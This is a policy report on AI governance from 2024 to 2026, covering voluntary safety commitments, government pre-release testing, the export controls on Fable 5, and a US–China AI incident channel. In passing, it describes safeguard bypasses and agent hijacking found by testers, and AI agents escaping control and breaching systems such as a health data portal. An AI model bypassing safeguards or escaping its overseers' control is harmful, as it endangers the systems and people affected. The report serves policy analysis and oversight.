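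Nobody appears to have enforced either the White House or the Seoul commitments in court. The closest case so far is Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under the state's law on deceptive and unfair trade practices. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) challenges OpenAI's marketing, including its statement that safety is "core to our mission" and its assurances to parents. Florida is seeking up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. In New Mexico's case against Meta over its social networks, where the penalty was also counted per violation, a jury found 75,000 violations, and at $5,000 each the total came to $375 million.

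OpenAI moved the Florida case to federal court, but a judge returned it to state court in September (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 2026). Two weeks later, Florida asked for a temporary injunction. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) reports that the injunction would stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety and from developing new models without independent safeguards and approval. OpenAI replied that it had already paused training of its most capable models until it was confident of additional safeguards. The court does not appear to have ruled on the request. Even if Florida wins, the case will mainly concern what a company tells its customers, rather than promises to share information with rivals.

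### How the White House signatories scored

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough check of the 2023 promises in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They scored all 16 signatories on 30 yes-or-no indicators, each drawn from the wording of the commitments. A company earned a point if its own publications up to 31 December 2024 showed it had done what the indicator described. Leaks, news reports and outside analysis did not count.

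Two researchers, working separately from the same documents, scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6% of them, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The team attributes much of the disagreement to the commitments' ambiguous wording. A court would probably also struggle to decide whether a company had kept these commitments.

The average score was 53.3% and the median 50%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%), Microsoft (73.3%), and Amazon and Meta (66.7% each). Apple came last with 13.3%, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The top six were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, and they averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other companies. The Forum publishes guidance that may have helped its members, but they are also large or specialised AI companies with more to report.

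Companies did best on labelling AI-generated images and sound, with an average of 92.2%, partly because those that made no such models got the points automatically. They did worst on the security of model weights. The paper gives two averages for this, 17% and 22.9%, because it gives Palantir zero in the text and full marks in the detailed results.

Four indicators concern information sharing:

| Indicator | Companies that met it, out of 16 | What counted |
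|---|---|---|
| Shares information with other companies | 9 (56.3%) | Sharing beyond what the company makes public |
| Shares information with government | 2 (12.5%) | OpenAI's and Anthropic's agreements to give the US AI Safety Institute access to their models |
| Has joined a forum or mechanism | 16 (100%) | Membership of the institute's consortium |
| Belongs to a forum that shares information on risks | 7 (43.8%) | Mostly membership of the Frontier Model Forum |

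All 16 companies had joined the consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, the government's testing body, now called CAISI. Membership required little of them, and only two could show an arrangement for giving the government non-public information. Meta claimed to have met the sharing commitment by publishing material about its models. Wang and colleagues gave Meta credit for this under public reporting, but not under information sharing.

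Public evidence is a poor guide to this kind of cooperation because much of it, such as one developer warning another about a security flaw, usually has to stay confidential. Outsiders may therefore see very little of a system that works well. Only the commitment on public reports required companies to publish anything. A score of zero means that the researchers found no adequate proof, but the company may still have kept its promise.

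The method can also make companies look better than they are, because a published policy can earn a point even if employees ignore it. A yes-or-no score does not measure how much a company shared or how quickly. It also does not show whether the company would have done the same without the promise. For example, all 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, but they have commercial reasons to do that.

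### How the Seoul signatories did

Checking the Seoul promise is easier, at least at first, because it is clear whether a company has published a framework. A week after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, found that most of the original sixteen signatories had not delivered everything they promised. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty eventual signatories had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The eight without one included Mistral, Inflection, the Technology Innovation Institute and, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), all three Chinese signatories. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

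In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their safety practices, so low scores were to be expected. But a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%.

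Anthropic and G42 scored 90% for saying what information they would share and with whom. (The researchers' organisation, SaferAI, had helped to write G42's framework.) Seven of the twelve scored 25% or less. OpenAI scored 10%, although Wang and colleagues had given it full marks for sharing. The two results are compatible, because Wang and colleagues looked for evidence of what OpenAI did. Stelling and colleagues looked at what it had committed to in its framework, and OpenAI could stop much of its sharing without breaking those commitments.

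Some companies weakened their frameworks after publishing them. xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards and changed "would" to "may" in several places. The third version of Google DeepMind's framework lets the company consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models when deciding whether to deploy the model. If several companies do this, one company's lower standards give the others a reason to lower theirs.

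In February 2026, Anthropic removed its promise to pause even if its rivals kept going. It published long explanations, as the Seoul text requires, but the change is hard to reconcile with that text's promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks the company cannot keep below its thresholds.

Companies do not always follow their safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues cite xAI, which had committed to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) proposes that companies hire outsiders to check whether they follow their frameworks. Anthropic and G42 have committed to such reviews, though Anthropic's cover only whether it followed its procedures.

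### Are the promises worth having?

Companies can make promises faster than governments can pass laws. Most leading developers had written safety frameworks before any law required them to. The Seoul text also brought American, Chinese, European, Korean and Emirati companies under the same commitments, which no national legislature could have done. Nobody knew in 2024 what a good framework looked like, so there was a case for letting companies try different versions and revise them.

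The same flexibility makes the promises easy to evade. *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, a post from the time of the summit, praised the text as close to the best commitment available, but complained that hardly anyone checked what companies' existing safety plans said or whether they followed them. At the earlier Bletchley Park summit, in November 2023, four developers had agreed to let governments test their models before release. Six months later, three of them had reportedly not given Britain's AI Safety Institute the agreed access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

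The evidence suggests that promises work reasonably well for getting companies to publish documents and join organisations. They have done much less to make companies accept outside checks or specific duties to share information.

These promises may have their most lasting effect on legislation. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of that framework. This adds a penalty to the Seoul idea, although Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. The fine is small compared with the revenue from a leading model. It also gives companies a reason to write vaguely, since a developer that promises a specific test by a specific date is easier to fine than one that promises to consider testing "as appropriate".

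## Testing agreements between developers and governments, 2024 to 2026

No US federal statute requires developers to submit models for testing before release, so an agency needs the developer's consent to examine one. The developers at Bletchley Park agreed to testing in general terms, but most had reportedly not acted on that agreement six months later. The later US agreements, each between one company and one agency, have led to far more testing. In June 2026, however, the US government used other legal powers to take two models off the market, and developers now have to consider those powers when deciding how far to cooperate.

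### How a government gets access

On 29 August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, announced separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive each company's major new models before and after release. It would also do joint research with the companies on measuring and reducing risks, and suggest safety improvements. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, describes the memoranda as not legally binding.

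CAISI announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, and renegotiated the two older ones to match the new administration's priorities. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that developers frequently supply versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. Evaluators use these versions to measure what a model could do for someone who got past its safeguards, since they would learn little from a model that refused every dangerous request. They can then test separately how hard the safeguards are to defeat. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings, which is useful when the test questions are secret.

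NIST does not appear to have published the full text of any of these agreements. Its announcements don't cover who owns the results, what CAISI may publish, how it must protect confidential material or how a company can withdraw. General law gives confidential material some protection. Federal employees commit a crime if they disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority, and the public-records exemption for confidential commercial information may also apply. A company can presumably withdraw from a non-binding arrangement by no longer sending models.

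Britain's AI Security Institute also depends on consent. The British government signed non-binding memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 and has published them. These statements of intent mostly concern investment and the use of AI in public services, so they are a poor guide to the terms on which the institute tests a particular model. Access has improved since the complaints of 2024, at least at Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) lists the institute among the organisations that spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards before launch.

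### What the testing has produced

By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. NIST gives the total but does not list the evaluations, so outsiders cannot tell how many found a problem or how often a developer changed anything as a result.

A few results are public. In late 2024 the American and British institutes published joint reports on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. CAISI has also published assessments of Chinese models. In one, mentioned in National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be roughly eight months behind the best models. This kind of evaluation needs no agreement with the developer, because anyone can download DeepSeek's weights.

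The clearest evidence that the agreements improve safety comes from accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic published in September 2025. CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined these flaws with a way of hijacking the agent could take control of the computer systems it was using. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Government testers also found a technique that defeated Anthropic's safeguards across a wide range of requests, and the company redesigned that part of its defences instead of blocking only that technique.

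These accounts show that government testers can find flaws the developers missed, and that a developer can act quickly on a private warning. The companies chose which cases to describe, so the accounts can't be used to estimate how often testing fails to find a serious flaw.

### The voluntary review in the June 2026 order

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The government's response was an executive order on 2 June, which set up a second route to unreleased models besides CAISI's agreements. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, officials had 60 days to create two things. The first was a classified test of models' hacking abilities, which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use to decide which models count as "covered frontier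 models". The second was a voluntary framework, which would let a developer:

- ask the government whether a model under development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose the partners who get early access.

The 30 days end when the model is released to trusted partners, which may be well before the public release. If Alder, the invented developer, planned to give a model to selected banks on 1 May and to everyone on 1 June, the government could have it from 1 April. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, reports that an earlier draft, from May, allowed up to 90 days instead of 30, and that some industry officials wanted 14.

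The order requires the framework to protect confidentiality and intellectual property, and to limit how the government uses and discloses what it receives. The order also specifies that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security argues that the president could not have created such a requirement anyway without support from an existing or new statute.

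### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used an existing statute to order Anthropic to cut off access to two versions of one model for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had released both versions on 9 June: Fable 5, with strong safeguards, for the public, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small group of organisations doing defensive security work. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone.

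Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and all eight that the company tried could write the same exploit. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders also argued in an open letter that the ability was not unusual, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. An unnamed White House official told Politico that the controls were a last resort after officials spent hours "begging" Anthropic to work with them.

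Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The new classifier also interrupts harmless programming work more often. This is another documented case of a developer fixing a flaw with government help, but a private company found the flaw, and the government expressed its concern by shutting the product down.

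The Commerce Department let some US organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. The public regained access to Fable the next day, after nineteen days without it. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. The department can reimpose the controls if the company does not meet these commitments or if circumstances change. Anthropic's 2023 promises to the White House carried no such penalty.

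The legal basis for the order is doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce used an "is informed" notice, a confidential letter telling one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence users from certain countries, including China and Russia, but the order covered foreign nationals from every country.

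Commerce also had to treat use of the model as an export. Under its rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as sending it to that person's home country. But Fable users get answers to their requests without seeing the model's weights or code. The department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and has said that potential access to technology is not by itself a release.

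The government could reply that a foreign rival can copy much of a model through distillation. A Harvard Law Review essay sees a weakness in this argument, since the rule on releases inside the country does not cover the version of a program that runs on a computer, even though skilled engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The essay calls the order's legal backing novel and uncertain, while Lawfare had earlier found it at least plausible on its face. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which may leave the court with little to decide.

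### The limited release of GPT-5.6

The two White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and science policy asked OpenAI to restrict the launch of GPT-5.6 while the administration built the new framework, and OpenAI agreed. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had made such a request of an American AI company before a release.

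On 26 June, OpenAI released the model to a small group of partners. The company wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had told the government which partners were taking part. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) described a stricter arrangement, in which the government had to approve each customer. It also reported that about 20 partners had access at launch.

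Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI presented its own case as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. But OpenAI objected to making this kind of process the "long-term default", and said it had agreed to it as the best path to a wider release within weeks. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved OpenAI's general launch.

### Does this amount to licensing?

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, concedes in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that no single step created such a system. He argues, however, that the steps together let the executive branch decide what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. OpenAI agreed to the government's request two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. In his view, the export controls are an implicit threat to every developer,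 so the framework is voluntary "in name only".

Conner fears that a president could use this power to favour a political ally or a company his family has invested in. Some on the right share Conner's view of the order's programme. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described it as a disguised requirement for government approval.

The order's disclaimer is weaker evidence against this view than it looks, because it limits only what one section authorises, and Commerce relied on export law instead. Another clause prevents anyone from using the order to enforce a right against the government, so a developer could not sue based on the disclaimer. The administration can therefore comply with the order's wording while using a different power to decide when a model goes on sale.

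The evidence for a settled system is still limited, consisting mainly of two episodes in one month. Commerce acted against Anthropic after a release, over a specific finding. There is no public example of what would happen to a developer that declined the review. The term "licensing" also overstates how orderly the process has been for developers. Licence applicants normally know the criteria and can appeal against a refusal, and licence holders have some protection against losing their licence, but Anthropic had none of these advantages in June.

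Developers' customers and the public cannot consult the rules either. The White House finalised the framework on 3 August but did not disclose the document, the tests or the starting date, according to the technology publication DIGITIMES (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). CBS News reported in September that this had not changed (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), and The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

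*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published in Lawfare in October, lists some unanswered questions about the framework, including which models it covers and whether a participant may still share models with foreign governments. A restriction on such sharing could end the British institute's early access to American models.

Secrecy about the tests themselves is easier to defend, because developers could more easily train their models to pass a hacking test if it were published. But the government could publish the threshold and keep the tests secret. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable, and cites older export controls as a precedent. These set public limits, such as the length of an encryption key, so companies could work out their obligations while the government kept its assessment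 methods classified.

### Proposals to put CAISI on a statutory footing

CAISI tests models but has no authority to restrict them. It has no statute of its own, so an administration can redirect or abolish it without Congress's approval. Lawmakers had drafted bills to give it permanent legal standing, but none had passed by May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The centre's dependence on the White House was already apparent that spring, when Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lost his job as director after four days, reportedly because officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic.

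The June order gave the NSA, the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency the leading roles in the new review, and gave NIST, CAISI's parent body, a consulting role. The Atlantic Council wants Congress to reverse this by making CAISI the lead evaluator, and to let the Commerce Department's export-control bureau restrict a model only after a written CAISI finding. Under its proposal, the government would have to document broad, ongoing harm before suspending a widely used model and send its finding to congressional committees within 48 hours. An emergency order would expire after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewing it.

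Under these rules, Commerce would have needed CAISI's support to shut down Fable, and CAISI apparently thought well of Fable's safeguards. The time limit would have made no difference, since the shutdown lasted only nineteen days.

The Atlantic Council warns that companies may stop sharing information if what they tell CAISI can lead to enforcement, yet under the Council's own plan, restrictions would start with a CAISI finding. To address this, it proposes that the threshold for a review not depend on what companies volunteer. This would help with decisions about which models to examine, but a developer would still know that a flaw it disclosed during the examination could end up in the finding.

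Conner's proposal mainly aims to limit the president's power. Congress would allow temporary restrictions on a model but require disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. Anthropic also supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, if a statute makes the process transparent, fair and clear.

### What a developer gives up and gains

A developer that cooperates gets expert testing, some of it based on classified knowledge, and a chance to repair flaws before criminals find them. It may also influence the standard that will apply to its rivals. It gives up time, some control over its early customers, and secrecy about its plans and weaknesses. Anthropic has promised the government early access to models, advance copies of its reports on misuse, staff, and a significant amount of computing power. A close relationship with Washington may also worry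 foreign customers. At the G7 summit in June, President Macron of France warned that an American power to switch models off would damage the AI companies themselves.

The government's coercive powers add another consideration. Suppose a review would delay Alder's model by a month, at a cost of $200 million, but would find flaws worth $50 million to fix. A shutdown after release would cost $1 billion. Alder gains from the review if

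b + (r − s)·L > c

where b is the value of the testing, c the cost of the delay, L the loss from a shutdown, r the chance of a shutdown if Alder refuses the review and s the chance if it accepts. With r at 20% and s at 10%, the left side is $150 million, so Alder refuses. If the government promised to leave reviewed models alone unless new evidence appeared, and s fell to 2%, the left side would rise to $230 million and Alder would accept. A threat that raised r to 30% would also be enough, bringing the left side to $250 million.

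The events of June 2026 gave developers reasons to revise both probabilities. Anthropic had let the US government test Fable's safeguards before launch but still had to withdraw the model three days after releasing it, which suggests that s can be uncomfortably high. The White House would presumably answer that Anthropic's mistake was to resist once officials raised the alarm. OpenAI's experience makes accepting a request look more attractive. The company had to wait about two weeks for a general launch, but it could serve some customers in the meantime and didn't have to withdraw a product after release.

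Threats can therefore make developers more likely to participate, but they are less useful for making developers candid. An agency can see whether a developer has submitted its model, but it can't easily tell whether the developer has described every weakness it knows about. Anthropic has now promised to notify the government of "significant" ways around its safeguards. The company will usually be the first to decide which ones are significant, and after June it has a strong reason to count only a few.

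## Agreements and contact channels between governments, 2024 to 2026

A testing agreement lets one government examine one company's models, but a dangerous model can cause harm in any country. Governments therefore also want to compare test results and warn each other of accidents. So far they have relied on memoranda, networks and summit statements that no court can enforce. Allies have mostly used these to share testing methods. The United States and China are still working out how to alert each other when something goes wrong.

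### The UK–US memorandum

Britain's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, and the US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, signed a memorandum of understanding on 1 April 2024. Donelan's statement to MPs, in the UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024), presented it as a way to carry out what governments had promised at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) summarises what the two national institutes intended to do:

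- develop a shared approach to testing models, including methods and infrastructure;
- carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model;
- work together on technical research;
- explore exchanges of staff;
- share information across the whole range of their work.

The document uses the verb "intend" throughout. British officials normally choose such wording for documents they don't want to be legally binding, and keep "shall" for treaties. Either government could stop cooperating without breaking any law.

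National law and contracts also override the promise to share information. If Alder, the invented developer, lent CAISI an unreleased model on condition that the results stay within the US government, the memorandum would not entitle the British institute to see them. Even so, the two institutes soon did more than the minimum. In late 2024 they issued joint reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, which the developers had supplied before release.

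### From safety to measurement

The two governments also said they would develop similar partnerships with other countries. Seven weeks later, at the Seoul summit, a larger group issued a statement of intent on the science of AI safety. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described itself as building on that statement when it launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its ten members, which do not include China, are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

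In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. MLex reported the new name under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). Britain and the United States had already dropped ‘safety’ from the names of their own institutes that year.

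The group's stated purpose also narrowed. In 2024 the institutes said they would help governments understand the risks of advanced AI and suggest solutions. The new purpose is to improve how evaluators measure what models can do. Governments that disagree about how much risk to accept can still agree on how to run a test, so the narrower purpose may have helped keep the group together. The drawback is that it includes no expectation that members act on a bad result.

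The network met again in Seoul in 2026, around the time it completed its first guidance on good practice. The guidance is meant for outside evaluators, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The members plan more guidance, especially on testing AI agents.

### Do different institutes get the same results?

The network ran its first joint test in late 2024 to try to answer this. Experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes led tests of Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download. They measured its academic knowledge, its performance in several languages, and how often it invented details missing from a text it had been given. They found that small differences in method could change the results, as could the techniques used to make a copy of the model run more efficiently.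 Scores from different institutes were therefore not automatically comparable, even for the same model and subject.

In 2025, Singapore led a larger exercise that tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Institutes from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Britain also took part. They translated more than 6,000 prompts to cover ten languages, including English, French, Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts tested whether the models would invade privacy, help with violent or non-violent crime, or infringe intellectual property, and whether their safeguards could be bypassed. Human reviewers and an AI model graded the answers.

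The safeguards varied in strength by language and type of harm. But the human and AI graders sometimes disagreed, and some prompts had to be adapted to the local culture as well as translated. If a model did worse in Telugu than in French, the cause could be the model, the translation or the grader. The participants recommended clearer instructions for human graders and more careful checks on the AI grader.

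These exercises were more useful for finding out why results differ than for ranking models. The 2026 guidance deals with the same problems. It covers the settings under which a model produces its answers, the criteria for scoring them, and how hard evaluators should try to bring out a model's full ability.

Canada's institute has argued that evaluators should be as open as possible with each other about the purpose and method of a test, but withhold the questions used in biological, chemical and cyber tests and the details of successful attacks on safeguards. This is sensible, but without the questions, other institutes can't repeat the tests for which a second opinion would be most valuable.

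### The United States and China before September 2026

Rival governments have more trouble agreeing on what to discuss. After President Biden and President Xi Jinping discussed AI at a meeting in California in 2023, officials from both countries met in Geneva in May 2024. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to US export controls (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). Jake Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally see an American proposal to limit any capability as a trap.

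Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Peru in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* (2024) quotes a White House statement affirming "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's official summary also put this position on record, though neither text set up inspections.

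Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks and found little interest. The arrival of Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026 increased the administration's interest. In May, President Trump and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, which China's foreign ministry confirmed to the South China Morning Post (2026). On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, notes that the two sides kept chip export controls out of that meeting, which may have helped them avoid a repeat of Geneva.

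### What each government said, and what is in writing

Trump and Xi approved the dialogue and an incident channel at their Washington summit later that week. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) and the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) describe both in almost the same words. The two governments' accounts matched less closely on other points, and least closely after the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November.

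| Subject | American account | Chinese account | Who put it in writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue (September) | Exchange views on risks and benefits, next by November | The same | Both |
| Incident channel (September) | The countries agreed to establish one | The same | Both |
| The term "super intelligence" (September) | The leaders agreed to use it | China "respects" the American wording | Only the US, as an agreement |
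| Human control of military decisions (November) | Bessent said on television that the leaders had agreed on it | Xi called in general terms for AI to stay under human control | Neither, as an agreement |

The White House reported an agreement on terminology, which the Chinese statement in Mint's *US-China AI hotline* neither confirmed nor denied. The terminology itself matters little, but the case shows that one government's account of a private conversation is weak evidence of what the other accepted.

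The same caution applies to the understanding on military AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement after the talks mentioned it. The nearest Chinese wording comes from a Xinhua report, relayed in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), which said Xi wanted the two countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control", a phrase that could refer to weapons or to other uses of AI, such as chatbots.

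Bessent described the agreement in two ways. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and then that no "major military operation" should begin without a person. The first version would require a person to take part whenever a drone chose a target, while the second would let a commander approve an operation and leave every later choice to software. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

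Trump also spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) mentions two American bills from June that would preserve human judgment in military uses of AI. Congress has not passed them. If it did, the US military would have a legal duty that the understanding with Xi doesn't create, though China could not enforce that duty.

### What a hotline has to specify

The line between Washington and Moscow is the best-known model for an incident channel. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between the leaders took hours to send, decode and translate. In June 1963 the two governments signed a memorandum setting up a direct teleprinter link. They preferred text to voice calls because it left a record and gave translators time to work. In 1971 they added an agreement on which nuclear incidents each had to report.

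| Question | Washington–Moscow | US–China AI channel |
|---|---|---|
| Who calls? | Heads of government, through a staffed terminal in each capital | Neither government has named an agency |
| About which events? | Among others, an unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation, or unidentified objects on missile-warning systems | "AI incidents", with no public definition |
| How fast? | Immediately, with prompt delivery to the other leader | Bessent wants prompt warnings, but no deadline is public |
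| How does the receiver know the message is real? | A dedicated line, with coding tapes that each side delivered through its embassy | Nothing is public |

The gaps in the right-hand column come from VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*, published just after the September summit, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), published two days before the Shenzhen meeting. Confidential papers may contain some of the missing details. As of early December, neither government appears to have announced that the channel is working.

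Deciding which events should trigger an incident channel is harder for AI than for nuclear weapons. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that one trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. A similar breach in China would meet Triolo's test, but might not meet Chan's if nobody was hurt and the portal kept working.

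How quickly one government can warn the other depends on companies too. The US government may not know that an American company's agent has escaped until the company reports it, whereas an army usually knows when it has lost control of a missile. Triolo therefore thinks that both countries first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then need a common threshold for passing reports on, and probably technical staff to run the channel. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, thinks both leaders should be told quickly about any incident that affects nuclear command systems.

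Authentication matters because a forged warning could start the crisis that the channel is meant to prevent. The coding tapes worked reasonably well for this, since a message that decoded into readable text had almost certainly come from someone with the matching tape. But authentication only establishes who sent a message, so if the US government reports that an attack on a Chinese port was an accident, the Chinese government still has to decide whether to believe it.

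### Why governments hold back

An honest warning between governments, like one between companies, exposes the sender's weaknesses, such as how a developer lost control of its model and which systems the model could easily enter. Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how the two sides protect such information. In September, Trump acknowledged the limits, saying he was "not looking to open it up" because the United States was ahead, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

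Bessent nevertheless said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing models before release. He also wanted to prevent a misunderstanding between the two systems, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing a general method, such as how to give an AI agent a realistic task, is compatible with Trump's position, but sharing the most revealing test questions and results probably isn't.

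Export controls remain China's main grievance. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. China's account of the meeting did not mention chips, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Leaving chips out of talks makes them easier to hold, but it also removes the concession China most wants from any agreement limiting its own AI.

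Some proposals would make access to chips a reward for accepting inspections. Belfield (2024) suggests in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that the institutes' network could grow into an international agency that checks whether countries regulate frontier AI properly. Only countries that passed would be allowed to import the most advanced chips. Inspectors could audit large data centres and send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that did not respond in time might be in use for an undeclared training run.

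The plan assumes that training a frontier model will continue to require huge, visible data centres, and Belfield accepts that the plan would be much less compelling if this changed. China would also have to accept the controls it objects to, since they are the basis of the scheme. The plan would do little for the Shenzhen understanding, because a data centre audit can't show whether an officer reviewed a drone's target before pressing the button.

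Contact channels can also fail when relations between governments worsen. The American and Chinese militaries have had a maritime safety agreement since 1998. China suspended the meetings held under it in response to House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022, and they resumed only in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. The two sides lacked this forum for those twenty months, when the risk of an incident was unusually high.

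### The value of talking anyway

A message can be useful even if nobody can verify it. Suppose an American company's AI agent disables the computers of a Chinese port, and Beijing thinks an accident and a deliberate attack equally likely. Suppose also that Washington would report 90% of accidents, and would send the same message as a cover story after 30% of attacks. These figures are invented. If the message arrives, the probability of an accident rises to

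0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.3) = 75%.

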